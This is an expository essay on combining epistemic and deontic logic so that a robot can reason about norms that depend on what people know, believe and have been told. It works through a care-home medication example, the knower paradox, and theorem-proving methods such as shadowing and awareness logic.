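# How a robot can represent what others know, believe and have said when it reasons about norms

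## Why a robot's duties depend on other minds, and the logic needed to say so

Much of what a robot working among people ought to do depends on what those people know, believe and have heard. This is a reason to combine epistemic logic, which deals with knowledge and belief, with deontic logic, which deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Both took their modern form from work that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951, and both have since been used in computer science, but they have developed largely separately. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), which proposes one way of combining them, finds that systematic links between the two fields are still limited, with a few notable exceptions.

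*Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on distributed artificial intelligence by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, distinguishes two uses for a logic of this kind. The robot can store the formulas and draw conclusions from them as it works, or its designers can use them outside the machine to specify and check its behaviour. Reasoning inside the robot has to be fast, while a designer's specification has to be expressive, and Singh, Rao and Georgeff doubt that one language can in general do both jobs.

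### A drug, a doctor and two nurses

In the day room of a care home, a doctor tells nurse 1 that a resident must not have a certain drug. A robot that carries medicines overhears, but nurse 2 is out of the room. Ten minutes later, the doctor and nurse 1 have gone, and nurse 2 asks the robot to fetch the resident's box of that drug.

If nurse 2 has not heard the instruction, the robot ought to warn her. But nurse 1 may have already told her, and she may want the box only to send it back to the pharmacy. Then a warning is unnecessary and a refusal gets in her way. Or the doctor may have withdrawn the instruction and told nurse 2, so the robot's information is out of date and a refusal keeps a sick person from getting her medicine. The robot sees the same room and hears the same request in each case, so rules that mentioned only drugs, residents and rooms would not let it tell the cases apart.

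### Operators for knowing, believing and saying

Logicians usually write such facts with modal operators, symbols that turn a whole sentence into a new one, as "nurse 1 knows that ..." does. (They could instead use a predicate, a symbol that describes an object, but they would then have to treat the known sentence as an object and name it, which can lead to paradox.) Let p stand for "the resident must not have the drug", g for "the resident gets the drug" and t for "the robot tells nurse 2 that p". The letters r, d, n1 and n2 stand for the robot, the doctor and the two nurses, and ¬ means "not".

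| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| K_n1 p | Nurse 1 knows that the resident must not have the drug |
| B_n2 ¬p | Nurse 2 believes that it is not so: the resident may have it |
| S_dn1 p | The doctor says to nurse 1 that the resident must not have the drug |
| O t | It is obligatory that the robot tells nurse 2 |
| P g | It is permitted that the resident gets the drug |

The position of the "not" changes the meaning. B_n2 ¬p means that nurse 2 wrongly believes p is false, whereas ¬B_n2 p means only that she does not believe p, perhaps because she is in doubt. S has the least settled meaning of the five. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use it both for messages from one agent to another and for public announcements. S_dn1 p does not imply p, since doctors can misspeak.

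### Possible worlds

The standard account of when a formula such as K_n2 p is true goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and uses possible worlds, which are ways things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines K_a φ as true in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world that a cannot distinguish from w.

The care home can be drawn as two boxes, each representing a possible world. Box w1 contains p and box w2 contains ¬p. The doctor has forbidden the drug, so w1 is the actual world. Nurse 2 has heard nothing either way and can't tell the two worlds apart, so a line marked n2 joins the boxes. The robot and nurse 1 heard the doctor and can tell the worlds apart, so they have no line between the boxes. Everyone has a loop from each box to itself, because nobody can distinguish a world from itself.

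The drawing shows which formulas are true at w1. The robot can reach only w1 itself, where p holds, so K_r p is true. Nurse 2 can reach both w1 and w2. K_n2 p is false because p fails in w2, and K_n2 ¬p is false because p holds in w1, so she does not know whether the resident may have the drug.

Operators can also be nested to express attitudes about attitudes, which logicians call higher-order. For example, K_r ¬K_n2 p means "the robot knows that nurse 2 does not know that p". This is true if nurse 2 does not know p in any world the robot cannot rule out. The only such world is w1, and she does not know p there, so the formula is true. The same method applies to K_r B_n2 ¬p, "the robot knows that nurse 2 believes that p is false", where the nurse's belief is mistaken.

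The small drawing implies, perhaps unintentionally, that nurse 2 knows that the robot knows whether the drug is forbidden. The robot knows p in w1 and knows ¬p in w2, so it knows the answer in both of the worlds that nurse 2 reaches, and by the definition this means she knows that it knows. If she has no idea that the robot overheard anything, the drawing needs more than two worlds.

Two boxes also cannot represent the case in which nurse 1 has already passed the warning on and the robot is unaware of it. A three-box model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits this case. In it, p is true in w1 and w2 and false in w3. A line for the robot joins w1 and w2, and a line for nurse 2 joins w2 and w3. In w1, the actual world, the robot and nurse 2 both know p. But the robot cannot rule out w2, where nurse 2 does not know p, so K_r K_n2 p is false in w1. The facts about the drug are the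 same in w1 and w2. Only nurse 2's knowledge differs, and that determines whether the robot has anything to tell her. No fixed, finite number of boxes is enough for every formula of this nested kind.

### Why knowledge must be true and belief need not be

The loops guarantee that whatever the agent knows is true. The actual world is always one of the worlds the agent cannot rule out, so if φ holds in all of those worlds, it holds in the actual world. In symbols, this is K_a φ → φ, or axiom T.

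Beliefs can be false, so a model of belief cannot require a loop at every world. Suppose nurse 2 read yesterday's chart, which allowed the drug, and trusts it. Her belief is then represented by an arrow from w1 to w2 and a loop at w2, with no arrow leading to w1. The only world she can reach from w1 is w2, where p is false, so B_n2 ¬p is true in w1 even though p is true there. Axiom T is therefore replaced by a weaker condition, that at least one world can be reached from every world. This condition gives axiom D, B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ, which rules out believing both a statement and its negation.

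Two further axioms concern an agent's view of its own mind. Under axiom 4, an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ, and under axiom 5, an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. Each has a counterpart for belief. T, 4 and 5, together with an axiom that closes knowledge under "if ... then", make up the logic S5. Replacing T with D gives KD45. Many authors use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, though both 4 and 5 are disputed. Hintikka rejected 5 for knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation, such as what a robot hears across a day room. Axiom 5 would be convenient, since a robot that satisfied it would always notice its own ignorance and could ask.

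Together, the two logics rule out mistaken beliefs about what one knows if we add the plausible principle that whatever one knows one also believes. Suppose nurse 2 believes she knows that the drug is allowed, but does not know it. By axiom 5 she knows that she does not know it, so she also believes that she does not know it. She now believes a thing and its opposite, which D forbids. Anyone who believes that they know something must therefore know it, and so it must be true. This means the combined logic cannot represent nurse 2 confidently relying on yesterday's chart when she is wrong. If we also assume that whoever believes φ believes that they know it, knowledge and belief become the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first result to Voorbraak in 1993 and the second to Kraus and Lehmann in 1986. A designer who wants a robot to recognise overconfidence has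 to weaken at least one of these assumptions, and axiom 5 for knowledge looks like the easiest to give up.

### Obligation and conditional obligation

Standard deontic logic treats O much as epistemic logic treats K. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, Oφ is true in a world when φ holds in every world acceptable from the first world's standpoint. Pφ abbreviates ¬O¬φ, so φ is permitted if it holds in at least one acceptable world. Every world must have some acceptable world, so Oφ and O¬φ cannot both be true there. A world need not be acceptable from its own standpoint. If every world had to be, Oφ would imply φ and nobody could break a rule.

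The "if" of ordinary logic is poorly suited to expressing duties that depend on what someone knows, because it makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Suppose we write "if nurse 2 does not know, the robot ought to tell her" in the obvious way, as ¬K_n2 p → O t. Once nurse 2 knows, this conditional is true, but so is "if nurse 2 does not know, the robot ought to lie to her".

Roderick Chisholm published a deeper puzzle in 1963, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. The same puzzle arises in the care home with four sentences: (1) the robot ought to tell nurse 2; (2) it ought to be that if the robot tells her, it logs the warning as delivered; (3) if it does not tell her, it ought not to log the warning as delivered; and (4) it does not tell her. These sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. With l for the logging, their natural translations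 are O t, O(t → l), ¬t → O¬l and ¬t. But then (1) and (2) yield O l, while (3) and (4) yield O¬l, which is a contradiction. Moving the O in (3), to get O(¬t → ¬l), makes (3) follow from (1). Moving the O in (2), to get t → O l, makes (2) follow from (4).

This is why many logicians prefer a two-place operator, O(φ|ψ), for "φ is obligatory given ψ". Bengt Hansson gave an early reading in 1969, on which φ holds in the best of the worlds where ψ holds. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), which uses the same calculus as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, presents the contradictions of the one-place "ought" as background to its own two-place O.

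Factual detachment turns a conditional duty into a plain one by deriving Oφ from ψ and O(φ|ψ). Hansson's reading does not support this rule, and applying it without restriction gives bad results. From "if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently" and the fact that he will kill her, it follows that he ought to kill her gently. A robot still needs some form of the rule, because a conditional norm cannot guide its actions if no plain duty ever follows from it. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, accept factual detachment outright. A designer writes down the conditional norms explicitly, and the logic computes which of them are in force. The logic also allows something to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, so a clash between two rules does not make every conclusion derivable.

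### What a norm is

A robot's designers must still decide which rules to give it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that each other do so. This demand distinguishes norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee and queue to buy it, but they only require each other to queue. Norms also depend heavily on context. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in various everyday scenes, 95 percent of the norms people mentioned belonged to only one scene. Malle and colleagues therefore also prefer a two-place operator, which relates an action to a context.

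On this definition, an agent represents a norm only if it knows that others follow the instruction and that they demand it. The rule itself need not mention other minds. "Wash your hands before entering a room" is about hands and rooms, but a robot that has it as a norm must know something about what the staff do and what they expect of each other. David Lewis argued in 1969 that conventions need still more. A red light works because drivers know what it means, know that other drivers know, and so on without end, which logicians call common knowledge.

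"Knows" may be stronger than the definition needs. Malle and colleagues note that people's beliefs about how widely others follow a norm are not always accurate, and they expect a robot to start with its designer's estimate and correct it by watching people and asking them. Such an estimate is a belief in the sense of KD45. The definition also fits the doctor's instruction awkwardly, because a minute after the doctor speaks nobody has yet followed it. The norm in the care home is presumably the general one, that staff follow a doctor's instructions about medicines, and the doctor's words supply the fact that makes it apply.

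### Where a mental state can enter a norm

The condition of a norm can be a mental state. "If nurse 2 does not know that the drug is forbidden, the robot ought to tell her" is written O(t | ¬K_n2 p). A different rule, O(t | K_r ¬K_n2 p), applies only when the robot knows that she does not know this. In the three-box drawing, the robot does not know whether the first rule's condition holds, but it can be sure that the second rule's condition does not. Engesser and Ciabattoni allow conditions of this type, but with belief instead of knowledge.

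A norm can also require knowledge. The formula O K_n2 p means that nurse 2 ought to know that the resident must not have the drug, and it can hold whether or not anybody has told her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such duties to know, like a doctor's duty to know that an illness has no cure, from duties that depend on what one knows. Norms can require ignorance too. In *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026) combine S5 knowledge with an obligation that one agent owes to another, to treat privacy as a right about what other people know. The resident's right that visitors not learn of her treatment has this form. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave out duties to hold or avoid a belief, which avoids a known paradox where the duty to know of a misfortune seems to make the misfortune itself obligatory.

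Finally, the p that someone believes can itself be a norm. "The resident must not have the drug" is the norm O¬g, and its negation is Pg, so the nurse who trusts yesterday's chart is in the state B_n2 Pg, which means she believes the resident may have the drug. She might accept the rule that a drug is forbidden if the doctor has forbidden it, but not know that the doctor has done so. In that case she needs the robot to tell her that fact. Or she might know what the doctor said but think it was only advice, in which case she needs the robot to tell her the rule. The logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguishes these cases because it applies factual detachment inside each agent's beliefs, so an agent who believes both a conditional norm and its condition also believes the resulting duty.

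All of these can occur in one formula. O(K_n2 O¬g | K_r B_n2 Pg) means that if the robot knows that nurse 2 believes the drug is permitted, then nurse 2 ought to know that it is forbidden. She cannot believe the one and know the other at the same moment, so a usable version has to mention times as well. The formula also requires more than O(t | K_r B_n2 Pg), which requires only that the robot tell her. A robot that announces the warning in a noisy corridor and moves on may have done what the second formula requires, but nurse 2 may still give the drug because she didn't hear it.

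## Predicates or operators for knowledge and belief

The formulas so far express knowledge with an operator, as in K_n2 p. A programmer might more naturally write Knows(n2, p) and treat "knows" as a two-place predicate like "owns". First-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, would then cover the robot's reasoning about minds as well as about rooms and medicines, and existing theorem provers could carry out that reasoning.

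English grammar allows "knows" to be treated as part of an operator or as a predicate. In "nurse 2 knows that the drug is forbidden", the words "nurse 2 knows that" can be read as an operator applied to the sentence "the drug is forbidden". Alternatively, "knows" can be read as a predicate relating the nurse to something named by "that the drug is forbidden". *Modal Predicates* (Halbach 2020) defends the predicate reading. Logicians pursued both approaches until the 1960s, when possible worlds gave operators a convenient semantics and a theorem by Richard Montague seemed to show that predicates lead to paradox.

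### The knife's owner

The simplest kind of predicate fails even before that theorem applies. An appendix to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* shows this with an agent, a, who knows that the killer is the owner of a certain knife. Moe owns the knife, but a does not know that Moe is the killer.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) | Given |
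| 2 | ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) | Given |
| 3 | Moe = owner(knife) | Given |
| 4 | K(a, Killer(Moe)) | From 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Contradiction | From 2 and 4 |

K is a predicate here. The first three lines describe a possible situation, so the mistake must be in line 4, which replaces "owner(knife)" in line 1 with "Moe". First-order logic always allows this, because the two terms refer to the same man. If the knife's owner is tall, then Moe is tall. But what a knows about a man depends on how a identifies him, so replacing one term with another for the same man can make a true statement about knowledge false. Logicians call a context extensional if the substitution is safe and intensional if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* has the standard example for belief: Lois believes that Superman is strong and does not believe that Clark Kent is.

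A designer can notice a contradiction, but without line 2 there would be none, and the robot would draw a false conclusion. Suppose nurse 2 knows that Mrs Hall must not have the drug but does not know that Mrs Hall is resident 17 in the records. The nurse asks the robot to put the drug on the tray for resident 17. The robot substitutes "resident 17" for "Mrs Hall", concludes that the nurse knows resident 17 must not have the drug, and therefore gives no warning.

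An operator avoids the problem if descriptions can refer to different people in different worlds. Suppose agent a cannot tell two worlds apart. In w1, the actual world, Moe owns the knife and is the killer, and in w2 Larry owns it and is the killer. The owner is the killer in both worlds, so K_a Killer(owner(knife)) is true in w1. Moe is not the killer in w2, so K_a Killer(Moe) is false in w1. So all three given lines are true together. Proper names are harder to handle, because if "Superman" and "Clark Kent" each refer to the same man in every world, possible worlds cannot distinguish Lois's two beliefs. A designer then has to treat at least one of the names as a disguised description.

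The same problem affects the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events start and end changeable conditions, called fluents, such as "the door is open". Since beliefs also start and end, a designer might add a fluent belief(a, f), meaning that agent a believes that fluent f holds. The RAIR Lab, a research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, warns against this. If belief(n2, forbidden(hall)) holds at some time and hall = resident(17), then belief(n2, forbidden(resident(17))) also holds at that time. Here "belief" is a function rather than a predicate, but the substitution is still valid because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The lab adds that more complex ways of encoding belief in first-order logic "all seem to fail".

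### Quoting the sentence

That verdict seems too broad. In *Languages with Self-Reference I*, Perlis treats beliefs as quoted sentences, so line 1 becomes Knows(a, "Killer(owner(knife))"). The quoted text is now a single name for a string of symbols. The string contains the letters of "owner" but no term that refers to Moe, so a prover cannot use line 3 to replace anything in it. Line 4 no longer follows, and the example stays within first-order logic.

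Quotation can also express the difference between knowing a thing and knowing which thing it is. Alice may have memorised the number 2345679 as her bank account number without knowing that it is Bill's telephone number. For "Alice knows Bill's number", Perlis writes:

∃x(Digits(x) ∧ Knows(Alice, concat(x, "= number(Bill)")))

Here ∃x means "there is an x such that", ∧ means "and", and concat joins strings. The formula means that there is a string of digits x such that Alice knows the sentence made by writing x in front of "= number(Bill)". Without the condition Digits(x), x could be the string "number(Bill)", and Alice would count as knowing Bill's number because she knew that Bill's number is Bill's number.

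The greatest advantage of quotation is that it lets a robot reason about sentences whose content it has not heard. With ∀x for "for every x" and ∃x for "there is an x", the formula ∀x(Said(d, x) → Bel(n1, x)) means that nurse 1 believes everything the doctor said, and ∃x(Said(d, x) ∧ False(x)) means that the doctor said something false. An operator needs a sentence after it, so B_n1 x is as ungrammatical as ¬x when x stands for an object. A designer could instead write S_dn1 φ → B_n1 φ once for every sentence φ, but this gives infinitely many formulas and, as Halbach points out, no obvious way to deny that they all hold, which is needed to translate "Nurse 1 does not believe everything the doctor said".

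This limit has already affected work on machine ethics. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* formalises a principle about when an agent may act despite harmful side effects, using an operator logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). Stating that an agent follows the principle in all situations would require quantifying over formulas, which the paper's version of DCEC does not allow.

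Quoted beliefs are of little use unless the robot can also remove the quotation marks. If John believes "President(Ronald Reagan)", a listener has to compare the quoted sentence with the facts to check whether John is right. The obvious rule is True("A") ↔ A, where ↔ means "if and only if". The logician Alfred Tarski showed that this rule is inconsistent in any language that can form the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Knowledge seems to include half of the rule, the step from True("A") to A, because whatever someone knows is true.

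### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Montague proved in 1960 that this half is enough to cause a paradox when combined with two other plausible assumptions. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states the three premises for a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. With "the robot" as the knower, they are:

1. Whatever the robot knows is true: Knows("φ") → φ.
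2. The robot knows every instance of premise 1.
3. If arithmetic proves that φ implies ψ, and the robot knows φ, then it knows ψ.

Premise 1 is axiom T. Premise 2 is natural if the designer has given the robot axiom T as one of its own principles. Premise 3 requires the robot to be good at arithmetic, which is a mild idealisation by the standards of epistemic logic.

Arithmetic is included because numbers can code sentences. Kurt Gödel used such a code to show that arithmetic can express self-reference, and his method yields a sentence κ for which arithmetic proves κ ↔ Knows("¬κ"). Informally, κ means "the robot knows that this sentence is false".

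Suppose κ is true. Then the robot knows ¬κ, and by premise 1 ¬κ is true, which contradicts the supposition. So κ is false. This argument uses only logic, the equivalence for κ and one instance of premise 1, Knows("¬κ") → ¬κ, so arithmetic proves that this instance implies ¬κ. By premise 2 the robot knows the instance, so by premise 3 it knows ¬κ. But "the robot knows ¬κ" is equivalent to κ, so κ is also true.

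Montague's theorem of 1963 needs only premise 1 and the rule of necessitation, under which the agent knows whatever the theory proves. It uses a sentence δ equivalent to "the robot does not know δ". If the robot knew δ, then δ would be true and the robot would not know it. So the robot does not know δ. This is equivalent to δ, so the theory has proved δ, and by necessitation the robot knows it, which is a contradiction. Replacing knowledge with belief does not help much. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) points out that, when belief is a predicate, an agent's belief in its own soundness is already "deadly", even if the agent is not sound.

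Even if nobody in a care home utters κ, self-reference can arise between speakers who each say something ordinary. Perlis imagines a robot, Sue, that talks to Bill. Bill says that whatever John told Sue about him is a lie. John told her that she can trust what Bill says. If John's statement is true, so is Bill's, which makes John's false. If John's statement is false, Bill's is true, which makes John's true. Neither statement is odd by itself, and Sue cannot know that they form a loop until she has represented both.

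The logic S5 has counterparts of all three premises but is consistent, because its language cannot form κ. Adding κ brings the contradiction back. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) derives it without any arithmetic, in a propositional logic with a knowledge operator, by taking the self-referential sentence as an axiom. So operators avoid the contradiction because they can express less, and a designer who extends the language has to check that the logic is still consistent.

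The usual extension is a quantifier over propositions. In ∀P(S_dn1 P → B_n1 P), the variable P takes the place of a sentence, so the formula is grammatical and means that nurse 1 believes whatever the doctor tells her. Around 1970, logicians including Kit Fine and Kaplan gave such variables a consistent reading, with P ranging over sets of possible worlds. Perlis's suspicion that these variables make modal logic as vulnerable as first-order logic is therefore too strong as a general claim.

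However, they also let us express another paradox, named after Frederic Fitch. Suppose a designer tells a robot that every truth can be known, perhaps to encourage it to ask questions. Let p be a truth that nobody knows, and write K for "somebody knows". Then p ∧ ¬Kp is true, so by the designer's rule it can be known. But anyone who knew it would know p, and it would also be true that nobody knows p, since only truths can be known. This is impossible, so the designer's rule implies that there are no unknown truths. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) keeps the quantifiers but restricts what may replace P to formulas built from propositional variables with ¬ and K, which excludes the conjunction p ∧ ¬Kp.

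### Repairs

The designer can keep the predicate by giving up premise 2. Everything the robot knows is still true, but the robot does not know this as a general principle. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* treats this as a possible resolution, and *The Rule of Global Necessitation* supports it with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge. Under that distinction, an argument from outside mathematics, such as an empirical one, might convince mathematicians that mathematics is sound. The designer also has to restrict necessitation, because applying that rule to premise 1 yields premise 2 again. This seems a serious drawback for a robot that has to explain why it relies on what it knows.

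Another repair divides the predicate into levels. Knows₁ applies to sentences that do not mention knowledge, Knows₂ applies to sentences that mention at most Knows₁, and so on. No predicate applies to a sentence that contains it, so κ cannot arise. But then "John has a false belief" has no single translation, because a listener does not know the level of the belief. Perlis notes that if we replaced the sentence with an infinite list, one item per level, nobody could finish asking whether John has a false belief. Bill and John would also each need a higher level than the other. A robot that reasons about norms needs predicates for more than knowledge, but Rosenblatt (2014), in *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach*, finds that a new paradox appears once knowledge and necessity are both predicates, and that giving both levels to avoid it is messy.

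Perlis instead changes the rule for removing quotation marks to True("A") ↔ A*, where A* is the sentence A with every ¬True("B") in it replaced by True("¬B"). For sentences that do not contain True, A* is the same as A, so the rule works as before. For the liar sentence, the robot derives both the sentence and the fact that it is not True, without contradiction. For Bill and John, it concludes that neither statement is True and can carry on with its work. The drawback is that "True" now means something narrower than "true", since the robot can prove a sentence that it must not call True.

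Gorbow applies a related idea to knowledge. Premise 1 becomes the single axiom Knows("φ") → True("φ"), which covers all sentences and needs no levels. The step from True("φ") to φ is allowed only when True("φ") has been proved, not when it depends on a supposition. In the derivation above, supposing κ therefore yields True("¬κ") but not ¬κ. The system keeps necessitation and closure under deduction, and Gorbow proves that it is consistent. This repair gives up less than the others, though it assumes that all agents know every theorem of the system.

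A compromise is to use a predicate for truth and operators for everything else. "Nurse 1 knows everything the doctor said" becomes ∀x(Said(d, x) → K_n1 True(x)), which is grammatical because True(x) is a sentence. Halbach and Philip Welch developed this approach for necessity in 2009. *Intensionality and Intentionality* (Banick, 2017) shows that their proof relies on a condition that fails for almost all possible-worlds theories of knowledge. The proof therefore does not carry over to knowledge, though the notation may still be useful for a robot.

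### Translating operators into first-order logic

A designer who chooses operators still needs a machine that can reason with them, and most work in automated reasoning has gone into first-order provers. The usual translation into first-order logic makes the possible worlds explicit. K_n2 p becomes ∀v(R_n2(w, v) → p(v)), which means that p holds in every world v that nurse 2 cannot tell apart from w. Descriptions also take a world as an argument, so Moe = owner(knife, w) does not justify replacing owner(knife, v) with Moe. This removes the knife-owner contradiction, and an ordinary prover can work on the translated formulas directly.

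The translation is sound for logics such as S5 and KD45, in which the conditions on the lines between worlds are first-order statements. It cannot express common knowledge, which depends on chains of lines of every finite length, because no first-order formula can describe these chains. There are also provers designed for modal logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) mentions a small but powerful one by Jens Otten, which handles first-order modal logics including standard deontic logic.

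DCEC has no possible worlds, so it cannot use this translation as it stands. According to the RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi*, the operators in logics of this family get their meaning entirely from inference rules, such as a rule that an agent knows whatever can be proved from what it knows. One could write those rules in first-order logic and treat the formulas as data. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* calls this accurate but "excruciatingly slow", because it uses the prover as a programming language. The fastest option is to turn each operator into a plain predicate, which brings back the contradiction about the knife.

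### Embedding operators in higher-order logic

Higher-order logic can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. A designer can therefore define a sentence as a function that returns true or false for each world, and the knowledge operator K_n2 as a function that turns one such sentence into another, following the possible-worlds definition of knowledge. The designer can then switch to a different logic by changing a definition, and can easily express "everything the doctor said" because the variable P can range over sentences. But two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds are then the same function, so an agent that knows one automatically knows the other.

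In *Robot Theory of Mind from Modal Logic*, Pease uses this method to help autonomous systems represent what other agents know and want. The project embeds a logic with quantifiers and several kinds of operator in higher-order logic, and adds a large common-sense ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and facts about them. Pease describes the resulting system as able to take other agents' knowledge and goals into account when it plans, and to explain its reasoning.

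The ontology is presumably SUMO, which Pease co-created and which has around 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements. Translating that much material into higher-order logic is a substantial task. *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (2023) reports that an earlier translation converted the syntax but left many aspects of the intended meaning unresolved. A prover can reason correctly from such a translation and still reach conclusions that the ontology's writers did not intend.

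*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak 2025, in work with Christoph Benzmüller) tests deontic logics on real norms by embedding them in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking higher-order proofs. Standard deontic logic was enough for parts of Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices. A logic with conditional obligation also handled duties that arise when someone has broken another duty, as in Chisholm's puzzle. In both cases the automated tools proved the conclusions that should follow and found counterexamples to those that should not.

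Duties that belong to particular agents were much harder. For one logic of agency and time, the tools proved most of the axioms, but the model finder could not find a model to confirm that the embedding was consistent, presumably because all of the logic's models are infinite. Lawniczak then added agents to the conditional logic in two ways. Giving each type of agent its own obligation operator worked for broken duties, and the tool found models with up to two possible worlds. A single operator that takes the agent as an input was more flexible, but it handled broken duties poorly, and the tool found no model with more than one world. A failed search does not show that a logic is inconsistent, but even the simple case of a robot that does not know whether nurse 2 has heard the warning took three worlds to draw, more than the tool found with either approach.

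These experiments did not yet include belief, although the Act depends on it. Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the regulation. An embedding that covered this article would need belief, obligation and agency together, and the last two were already difficult to combine.

### Shadowing

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe a method for DCEC that keeps the first-order prover. Before each call to the prover, the method substitutes a fresh symbol with no internal structure for each formula that begins with a modal operator, a step they call shadowing. In the knife example, line 1 becomes A₁, line 2 becomes ¬A₂, and line 3 stays as it is. A₁ contains no term for the knife's owner, so there is nowhere to substitute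 "Moe", and the prover finds no contradiction.

Shadowing alone would also hide reasoning that the robot needs, so the method alternates between calling a prover on the shadowed formulas and applying modal rules to the original ones. Suppose the robot believes that nurse 2 has not heard the warning, and that if she has not, it ought to tell her. The program must determine whether telling her is one of the robot's goals. The first call to the prover fails because the prover receives two unrelated symbols and has to prove a third. The program then applies the modal rules. Under one rule, an agent has a goal if it believes that it has a conditional duty to pursue it and that the condition holds. Applying this rule adds the goal to the list of formulas, and the second call succeeds. If a round adds nothing new, the program reports failure.

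The program also runs the same procedure on the contents of each agent's beliefs. If agent a believed that the knife's owner is the killer and that Moe owns the knife, a could come to believe that Moe is the killer. Substitution is safe here because a believes the equation.

The same feature also appears to block some valid inferences. "For every resident x, nurse 2 knows that x must not have the drug" should imply that nurse 2 knows this of Mrs Hall. But the shadowed formula no longer contains x, so the first-order prover cannot substitute her name for x, and a modal rule would have to do it.

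Shadowing is the most flexible of the three methods for adding operators, since a designer can write rules for speech or intention without first finding a possible-worlds account. But this leaves no worlds against which to check the rules. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave proofs of soundness and completeness for their algorithm to future work. They say that they cannot compare it directly with other modal provers because no similar system exists for DCEC, and they plan to isolate fragments that would allow a comparison. Their claim that shadowing is fast without sacrificing consistency is plausible from the way it works, but no head-to-head measurement against translation or embedding supports it.

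## What "knows" claims about a person, an organisation or a machine

A robot that stores K_n2 p attributes more knowledge to nurse 2 than a colleague would by saying "nurse 2 knows that Mrs Hall must not have the drug". On the possible-worlds definition, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Hintikka noticed this problem and named it logical omniscience, as Halpern and Rêgo (2018) recall in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*.

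### The conclusion a tired nurse never drew

Suppose nurse 2 is in the tenth hour of a night shift. At the start of the shift, she read in the chart that Mrs Hall takes a blood thinner (q). She also knows the home's rule that if Mrs Hall takes a blood thinner, Mrs Hall must not have the drug (q → p). The nurse has been busy since then and has not inferred p. Now she asks the robot for the box.

The definition still makes K_n2 p true:

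1. She knows q, so q is true in every world she cannot rule out.
2. She knows q → p, so q → p is also true in every one of those worlds.
3. Any world where q and q → p are both true is a world where p is true.
4. So p is true in every world she cannot rule out, and that is what K_n2 p means.

In this model, every agent also knows all logical truths. For example, "either the resident takes apixaban or she does not" is true in every world, so nurse 2 knows it even if she has never heard of apixaban.

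These arguments do not use axioms T, D, 4 or 5, so weakening those axioms does not help, and the same steps work for belief. Giving up possible worlds is not enough either. DCEC does not use them, but its rule that an agent knows whatever can be proved from what it knows has the same effect. Under the version of the rule in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the agent also keeps this knowledge at all later times, so it never forgets what it read at the start of a shift.

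In the care home, this causes two problems. Under the rule O(t | ¬K_n2 p), the robot must warn nurse 2 if she does not know p, but the robot calculates that she does know, so it hands over the box without warning her. If Mrs Hall is then harmed, the robot's log records that the nurse gave the drug knowing it was forbidden, just as it would for a nurse who heard the doctor, understood and went ahead anyway. Nurse 2 was at worst careless, and the robot appears to have had no duty to speak, although a one-sentence warning could have prevented the harm.

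### Awareness

The best-known remedy separates the information a person has from the matters she has in mind. In Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), one of three logics requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Their later logic of general awareness, which Halpern and Rêgo set out, has three operators:

- K_a φ keeps its possible-worlds definition but now stands for *implicit* knowledge.
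- A_a φ, "a is aware of φ", is true in a world if φ belongs to a set of sentences that the designer has assigned to a in that world.
- X_a φ, "a *explicitly* knows φ", is true if K_a φ and A_a φ are both true.

Suppose the designer puts q and q → p into nurse 2's set but leaves out p. She then knows both premises explicitly but the conclusion only implicitly. The log can now record K_n2 p ∧ ¬X_n2 p, which means that she had the information and did not use it. That is the right starting point for asking whether she should have. A warning rule with the condition ¬X_n2 p would also have made the robot speak.

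The logic allows any set, so the result depends on how the designer fills it. Halpern and Rêgo mention two readings of "aware of φ": that the agent is familiar with the basic propositions in φ, or that it can work out whether φ is true within a given time. On the first reading, the tired nurse's problem returns. She is aware of q → p, so she is familiar with p and therefore aware of it. Since she also knows p implicitly, she knows it explicitly. This reading suits someone who lacks a concept. For someone who has the concepts but has not done the reasoning, the designer needs the second reading and some estimate of what a tired person can work out in the given time.

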